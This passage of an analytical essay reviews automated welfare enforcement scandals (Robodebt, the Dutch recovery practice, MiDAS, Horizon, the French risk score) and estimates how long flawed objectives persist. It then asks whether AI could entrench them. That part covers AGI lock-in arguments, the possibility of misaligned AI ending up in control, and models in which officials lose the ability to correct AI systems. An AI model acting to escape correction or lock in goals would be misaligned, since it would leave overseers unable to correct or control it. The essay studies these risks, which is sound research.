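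The fund's results suggest how much the choice of checks can affect what it finds. In 2025, automatic comparisons with other agencies' data found €243 million in overpayments and €200 million that the fund owed to claimants. Inspectors' visits and interviews found €420 million in overpayments but only €57 million owed to claimants. The score cannot explain the whole difference, because inspectors deal with more complicated cases and the score selects only some of them.

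### From the first warning to the end

The table dates each practice from its start until the authorities stopped it or a court rejected it. The earliest warnings are only the earliest known, and some were not public.

| Practice | Period | First known warning | Time from warning to end | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Late 2014, government lawyers | 5 years | 400,000–500,000 |
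| Dutch strict recovery | 2005–2019 | March 2017, internal lawyer | 2 years 7 months | About 40,000 parents |
| MiDAS automatic fraud findings | 2013–2015 | April 2015, lawsuit | 4 months | About 40,000 |
| Reliance on Horizon's accounts | 1999–2019 | By 2004, expert in a civil case | About 16 years | About 1,000 convicted, thousands more lost money |
| French risk score | About 2010 to at least April 2026 | 2016, sociologist's study | At least 10 years | Disputed |

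The five practices ran for a total of about 33 years after someone had warned about them, and four of them ended. This total treats the French score as right-censored and counts Robodebt only from its start. The resulting hazard is about 12% a year, which gives a half-life of just under six years. With only four endings, however, the half-life could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twenty years, even if the hazard was constant and the cases were typical.

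The dates of the warnings are also uncertain. Lawyers for unemployed people in Michigan had noticed problems before the lawsuit, so four months is probably too short. The Dutch count would be much longer than two and a half years if it started with the first parents who complained.

### What stopped them

A court ruling or a pending lawsuit came immediately before each of the four endings. These cases mattered because they threatened the whole practice. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 wrong debts a month, one person in twenty appeals, and the agency concedes each appeal. It cancels 50 debts and can still collect the other 950, and no judge rules on the method. Australia's tribunal decisions worked much like this until the Federal Court case.

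Courts can also keep a faulty system going. The Dutch court had earlier ruled that strict recovery was lawful, and English criminal courts convicted subpostmasters based on Horizon's records. In both countries, journalists and campaigners helped bring the problem back before judges. This took years, and their contribution is hard to separate from that of the lawyers and politicians who used their work.

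Auditors and ombudsmen have a mixed record. The Dutch Ombudsman's report gave critics an official finding to cite, but the Australian Ombudsman's report did not stop Robodebt, and Michigan's auditor reported after the automatic findings had ended. Political turnover stopped none of the five systems. The same parties governed Australia throughout Robodebt, Britain's change of government in 2010 left Horizon in place, and the French score has continued under three presidents. After Robodebt had ended, a new Australian government set up the Royal Commission, which helped establish what had gone wrong.

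### What remained afterwards

Australia stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for a debt, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes that the government reduced all debts based wholly or partly on it to zero. But the government still recovers overpaid benefits, as does the Dutch tax authority, so the objective outlasted both practices. That objective is legitimate, and the courts had objected to how officials pursued it.

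Michigan's unemployment agency stopped one kind of automatic decision but went on using the same system, MiDAS, for years. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), a response to an audit, shows that MiDAS could still decide some kinds of fraud case on claims made under a 2020 pandemic relief law. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. These figures do not show that the old error rate returned. *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic era issues either resolved* (2023) reports that the agency had chosen a replacement system and expected it to be fully working in 2025.

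The French score might lose much of its purpose even without a ruling against it. If it mainly detects mistakes in income declarations, preventing those mistakes would leave it less to detect. Since March 2025 the fund has prefilled income declarations for 6.4 million recipients with data from employers and other agencies, and 96% of the declarations go through without a request for changes. The fund's head of fraud control expects some checks on declared income to become unnecessary, with the full effect in March 2027.

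### Cases that nobody has exposed

We know about all five cases because somebody exposed them, so they probably give too short an estimate of how long faulty systems last. Another Australian error, called income apportionment, lasted much longer than Robodebt and drew far less attention while it continued. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the benefits agency had unlawfully divided people's earnings between reporting periods from at least 2003 until 2020. But agencies may fix many faults within weeks, and those don't become scandals either.

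The cases also involve fixed rules, ordinary accounting software or statistical scores. Robodebt used the same formula for everyone, so one legal challenge could undermine hundreds of thousands of debts. But a language model's errors can differ from one case to the next, so proving one decision wrong may provide little evidence about the others.

In an early example from 2025, ProPublica reported that a member of President Trump's cost-cutting team had used a language model to label US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", meaning that the government could cancel them. The instructions classed work that did not directly support patient care as dispensable, but the model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed the suggestions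 before cancelling anything. No inquiry has established how many cancellations resulted from the model's mistakes, so the case cannot yet be added to the table.

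## What the findings imply for objectives embedded in AI

Robodebt and similar schemes ran for years after the first warnings, even though people still did much of the work around the software. An AI system might handle a whole case, from reading the claim to answering the complaint. That would weaken some of the causes that have ended institutions and could strengthen a few others.

### Turnover, discretion and refusal

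Routines can change when staff leave, but software largely removes this source of change. An agency can run a thousand identical copies of a model and keep running them after everyone who set them up has retired. The agency may also find the model harder to give up, because the staff who could do the work without it will be gone.

Leaders still change as long as people are formally in charge. US agencies were more likely to end under a president from the other party, but a change of government stopped none of the five automated practices. AI could make a new leader's orders easier to carry out, since fewer reluctant staff would need persuading. Leadership turnover might then end more objectives than it does now, although it could also introduce bad ones faster.

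Lenient staff can hide the harm a bad rule does, as the clerks in the benefits office did. Software that applied the deadline strictly would do more harm each month but would also prompt a review sooner. This advantage disappears if an AI system also handles the complaints and settles each one by paying the person who complained. If 1,000 people wrongly lost a payment and 50 complained, managers would see 50 satisfied claimants and no reason to reconsider the deadline, while the other 950 would go unpaid.

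An official who signs off each decision could catch such errors, but checking takes effort. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people decide whether to check an AI system's work. In the model, the choice depends on how much they trust the system, which errors they have noticed and how much effort checking takes. Users who mainly want to get through a lot of work may settle into accepting nearly everything, because fluent and mostly accurate answers rarely prompt them to look for mistakes.

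Hila argues that this can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that suit each person leave everyone worse off. Suppose ten officials use the same system. Checking takes 3 points of effort from an official, and the resulting corrections are worth 1 point to each of the ten. If all ten check, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 points. An official who stops while the others continue gets 9, so everyone has a reason to stop, but if nobody checks, they all get 0. A manager could prevent this by requiring the checks. Hila's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often people stop checking. But almost half of the Michigan fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong too, so involving a person doesn't guarantee that errors are caught.

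Institutions also depend on people who could refuse to cooperate, such as the border guards who let the crowds through in Berlin in 1989. Automated enforcement would have no private doubts, so it would not join a cascade of opposition. In an ordinary agency, refusal is usually quieter. An employee might talk to a journalist or testify in court, and an agency that replaces that employee with software loses a potential witness.

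An AI system might leave a fuller record of its decisions than a clerk would, but the record helps only if outsiders can see it. The subpostmasters could not get the Horizon records they needed. Developers could design a system to refuse unlawful instructions. Such a system might stop some abuses sooner than human staff would, but it would not help against a harmful objective that is legal.

### Competition, new generations and drift

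Outside competition does little to end bad objectives in public agencies, but it matters much more between states. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky considers such competition the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because a government with complete control of its own society could still be attacked by another state.

New generations can change what people believe, but they don't directly change stored software. In an agency run by AI, young people with different values could change its objective only by becoming, or influencing, the voters, judges and ministers who can order a change. That may be enough as long as those orders are followed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a more extreme possibility, in which people choose the preferences of their successors, both artificial and biological.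 Values could then pass from one generation to the next without the losses that have let societies change.

Software could make drift worse because it keeps applying a rule exactly as written, even when changed conditions give the rule a different effect. The French family-benefits model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 in six months. If prices rise by 3% a year and nobody changes the threshold, in twenty years it will be worth only about €330 in today's money, and the fund will be searching for much smaller errors. Experienced inspectors might start to ignore trivial cases without being told to, but the software would keep using the old figure.

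### The argument that AGI could preserve a goal for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes a much stronger claim about how long AI could help institutions last. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

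The argument begins with preserving an institution's goal. Written rules record too little to settle every new case. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about modern technology. An institution's founders could instead spend a long time explaining to an AI system what they wanted, and later generations could consult a stored copy of that system. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in software, they could store the founders' own minds.

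Digital copies of a goal can also correct each other's errors. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of damage in a given year, and a majority vote then restores the damaged ones. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.001%. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Error correction would not protect the goal from a faulty update that damaged all the copies at once, or from someone with authority over the system who deliberately changed every copy.

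Next, something has to carry out the goal faithfully. Human staff always have other wishes, such as status or an easier workload, but AGI systems could do all the work an institution needs to survive. This step assumes that researchers can solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think an easier version would be enough, because the systems would need only human-level ability and an institution without serious rivals could use slow and expensive safety methods. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, which would not bring back the old sources of change.

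Even an aligned system might change its goals as it learns. The researchers call this "value drift". Unlike the drift of a benefit that loses value to inflation, it changes the goal itself. They suggest several safeguards:

- The institution could restart the original version of the system to judge difficult cases.
- It could often reset working copies to a state it has already tested.
- Several copies could judge the same case separately and take a majority vote.
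- Copies that have learned less since the start could supervise those that have learned more.

Forethought compares the first safeguard to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But the original version of the AI would first have to learn how the world had changed, and its answer might depend on who explained this and in what order. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the case. An institution still worried about value drift could avoid troublesome ideas altogether, and in the extreme case stop philosophical and technological progress, but it would then be keeping its goal partly by never examining it.

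A leader's death is one of the events that have toppled governments, but its importance is uncertain. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power for reasons other than ageing, while a party that survives its leader may change course under the next one.

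Coups usually need soldiers or police to take part or stand aside, so a government that filled those roles with aligned AI would remove that danger. This would not be enough to protect it from invasion and popular revolt. The argument for the longest durations depends on an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could watch everyone who might threaten it. In 2022, renting computing power that the researchers thought roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, constant surveillance would cost $87,600 per person per year. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $876, which a rich and determined government could afford.

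Karnofsky describes several ways competition between powers might end. The first power to develop very advanced AI might gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might prove easier to defend than to attack. None of these is certain, and if rivals remain, even perfectly loyal AI systems might lose a war.

Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about storing goals and defending a dominant institution than about keeping AI systems faithful to those goals. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability reaches 63% after 1,000 years. This reasoning works only if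 the yearly chance never falls towards zero and the state is truly permanent. A state with even a 0.01% chance of ending each year would not be permanent, since its half-life would be about 6,900 years.

An ordinary benefits agency meets few of these conditions. It can copy its software exactly, but it has no army, it depends on a legislature for money, and courts can overrule it. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect one agency's flawed objective to last for centuries, unless the government around it has also become almost impossible to change.

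### Replacing the model and replacing the objective

Companies replace AI models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT just over two years later. But a flawed objective can outlast the model it is embedded in. The French fund kept ranking claimants through the lives of several models.

An objective can pass from one model to the next through written instructions, the measure managers use to judge success, or the training data. Suppose an agency trains a new model to reproduce 100,000 decisions by the old one, which selected poor households for checks too often. The new model will probably do the same without being told to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later systems "foundational imprints". His examples include the choice of training data and the rules about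 whose instructions a model should follow.

Replacing a model still gives people an occasion to reconsider its objective. If an agency changes models every two years and has a 10% chance of changing the objective each time, the yearly hazard from this source is

−ln(0.9) / 2 ≈ 5.3%

which gives a half-life of about 13 years. If the chance is only 1% at each replacement, the half-life is about 138 years. The models last equally long in both cases. A procurement rule that required managers to justify the objective before buying a new model could therefore matter more than the speed at which technology improves.

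Instructions for AI are also easy to rewrite. Changing how 10,000 employees work may take months of training and negotiation, while an agency could change the instructions for 10,000 copies of a model overnight. This weakens two of the mechanisms that preserve institutions, because nobody has to learn new skills and the copies have no truce over workload to defend. But it doesn't remove veto points or the influence of people who profit from the objective. Raising the figure in the US minimum wage law would also be a small edit, but Congress would have to agree to it first.

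Objectives that are easy to rewrite also make reforms easier to undo. A minister could remove a harmful objective in one afternoon, and the next minister could restore it just as fast, without rebuilding an office or finding trained staff. Such an objective might have a high hazard rate and still be in force most of the time.

### Models of feedback between people and AI

So far, the people who can order a change have had views of their own. If AI systems influence those views, they might also affect how soon anyone wants to change the objective. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant.

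In their model, circumstances keep changing, and people gradually adapt their values to fit. Each assistant learns its user's values from the past and pulls the user back towards them. If circumstances change at a steady speed, a single user ends up a fixed number of steps behind, which is

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from circumstances.

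In an extension of the model, institutions also follow public opinion, at a rate *κ*. People who adapt slowly then hold their institutions back, which gives them less reason to adapt. Tomašev and his co-authors call this "double stagnation". Society changes at only a fraction of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce:

1 / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)]

The table uses the researchers' default values of 0.1 for *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, and an invented value of 0.05 for *κ*.

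| Strength of the assistant's pull (*α*) | How far the user lags behind | Speed of social change with double stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 14% |

An assistant that updated its picture of the user five times as fast would cut the lag in the last row from 120 steps to 40. The researchers conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. They also suggest weakening an assistant's pull when its user is struggling to keep up, although a real assistant couldn't directly measure that struggle.

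The risk that Tomašev and colleagues call "value lock-in" is a delay in their simplest equations. If circumstances change once and then stay the same, the assistant's picture of the user eventually comes to match the user, and its pull disappears. In the long run, the user's remaining gap halves about every 14 steps without a pull and about every 89 steps with a pull of 0.5. This may help explain why people under a strong pull still seemed trapped at the end of a 150-step simulation.

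These results come from equations and simulations, so they don't measure the effect of any real assistant. The simulated population is also fixed, with no births or deaths, which removes one of the main ways real societies change. The model also treats adapting to new circumstances as good for people, but if a society were sliding towards persecution, an assistant that kept reminding its users of their older values might protect them.

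*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how the people formally in charge could lose the ability to correct an AI system. In the model, governments concentrate on visible crises and neglect slower problems. The experts who worked on those problems leave, so officials hand more decisions to AI and become less able to question its objectives. In the simulations, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions.

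Those periods come from a simulation, not from the records of real agencies. The paper also assumes that institutions whose expertise falls below a certain level will no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild it, and much of its pessimism follows from that assumption. However, agencies may not need to correct themselves. Lawyers, journalists and claimants outside the agencies did much to end Robodebt and expose Horizon. Sahoo's argument would be more worrying if those groups also came to depend on AI systems that shared the agency's objective.

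Jedlička makes a broader objection to accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more functions until institutions no longer serve people. He argues that two accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose work or influence may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

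This is a good reason not to assume the public will be passive, but it doesn't show that resistance will succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects AI companies, their employees and others who depend on the technology to form a powerful group to defend it, much as landowners spent money to keep labour repression. People can also organise against a harm only if they notice it. The Luddites knew which machines threatened their wages, but a household that an algorithm selects for a check may never learn why it was chosen.

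### How much the half-life could change

How long a flawed objective lasts depends heavily on which causes of its ending AI removes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in an agency run by people, such an objective has a 2% chance each year of being ended by the agency's own staff and leaders, 1% by courts and legislatures, and 1% by rivals or lost funding. The total is 4% a year, so the half-life is 0.69/0.04, or about 17 years.

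| Situation | Total yearly hazard | Half-life | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out the objective | 4% | 17 years | 14% |
| AI removes the risk from staff and leaders | 2% | 35 years | 37% |
| AI removes that risk but adds a new one of 2% | 4% | 17 years | 14% |
| All risks together fall to 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 years | 95% |

Automating the staff and removing the influence of new leaders would double the half-life in this example. To make the objective last for centuries, somebody would also have to disable nearly all the outside checks. AI might also create new risks for the objective. The supplier might withdraw the model, each new version might prompt a review, or an error might harm so many people at once that it causes a scandal within months.

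Nobody knows the values of these hazards. The figure of 3.8% a year for US agencies applies to organisations rather than their objectives, and the estimate of 12% a year for automated practices rests on only four endings. We also don't know how much of each hazard AI would remove, or whether the hazards are independent. A government that automates its agencies to escape scrutiny may also weaken its courts, which would lower several hazards at once.

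Showing that an objective's annual hazard had fallen as low as 0.1% would take a great deal of evidence. If the hazard were 0.1%, researchers who followed 300 automated agencies for ten years would have about a 5% chance of seeing no endings. They would need at least 3,000 agency-years without an ending to be fairly confident that the hazard was lower than that.
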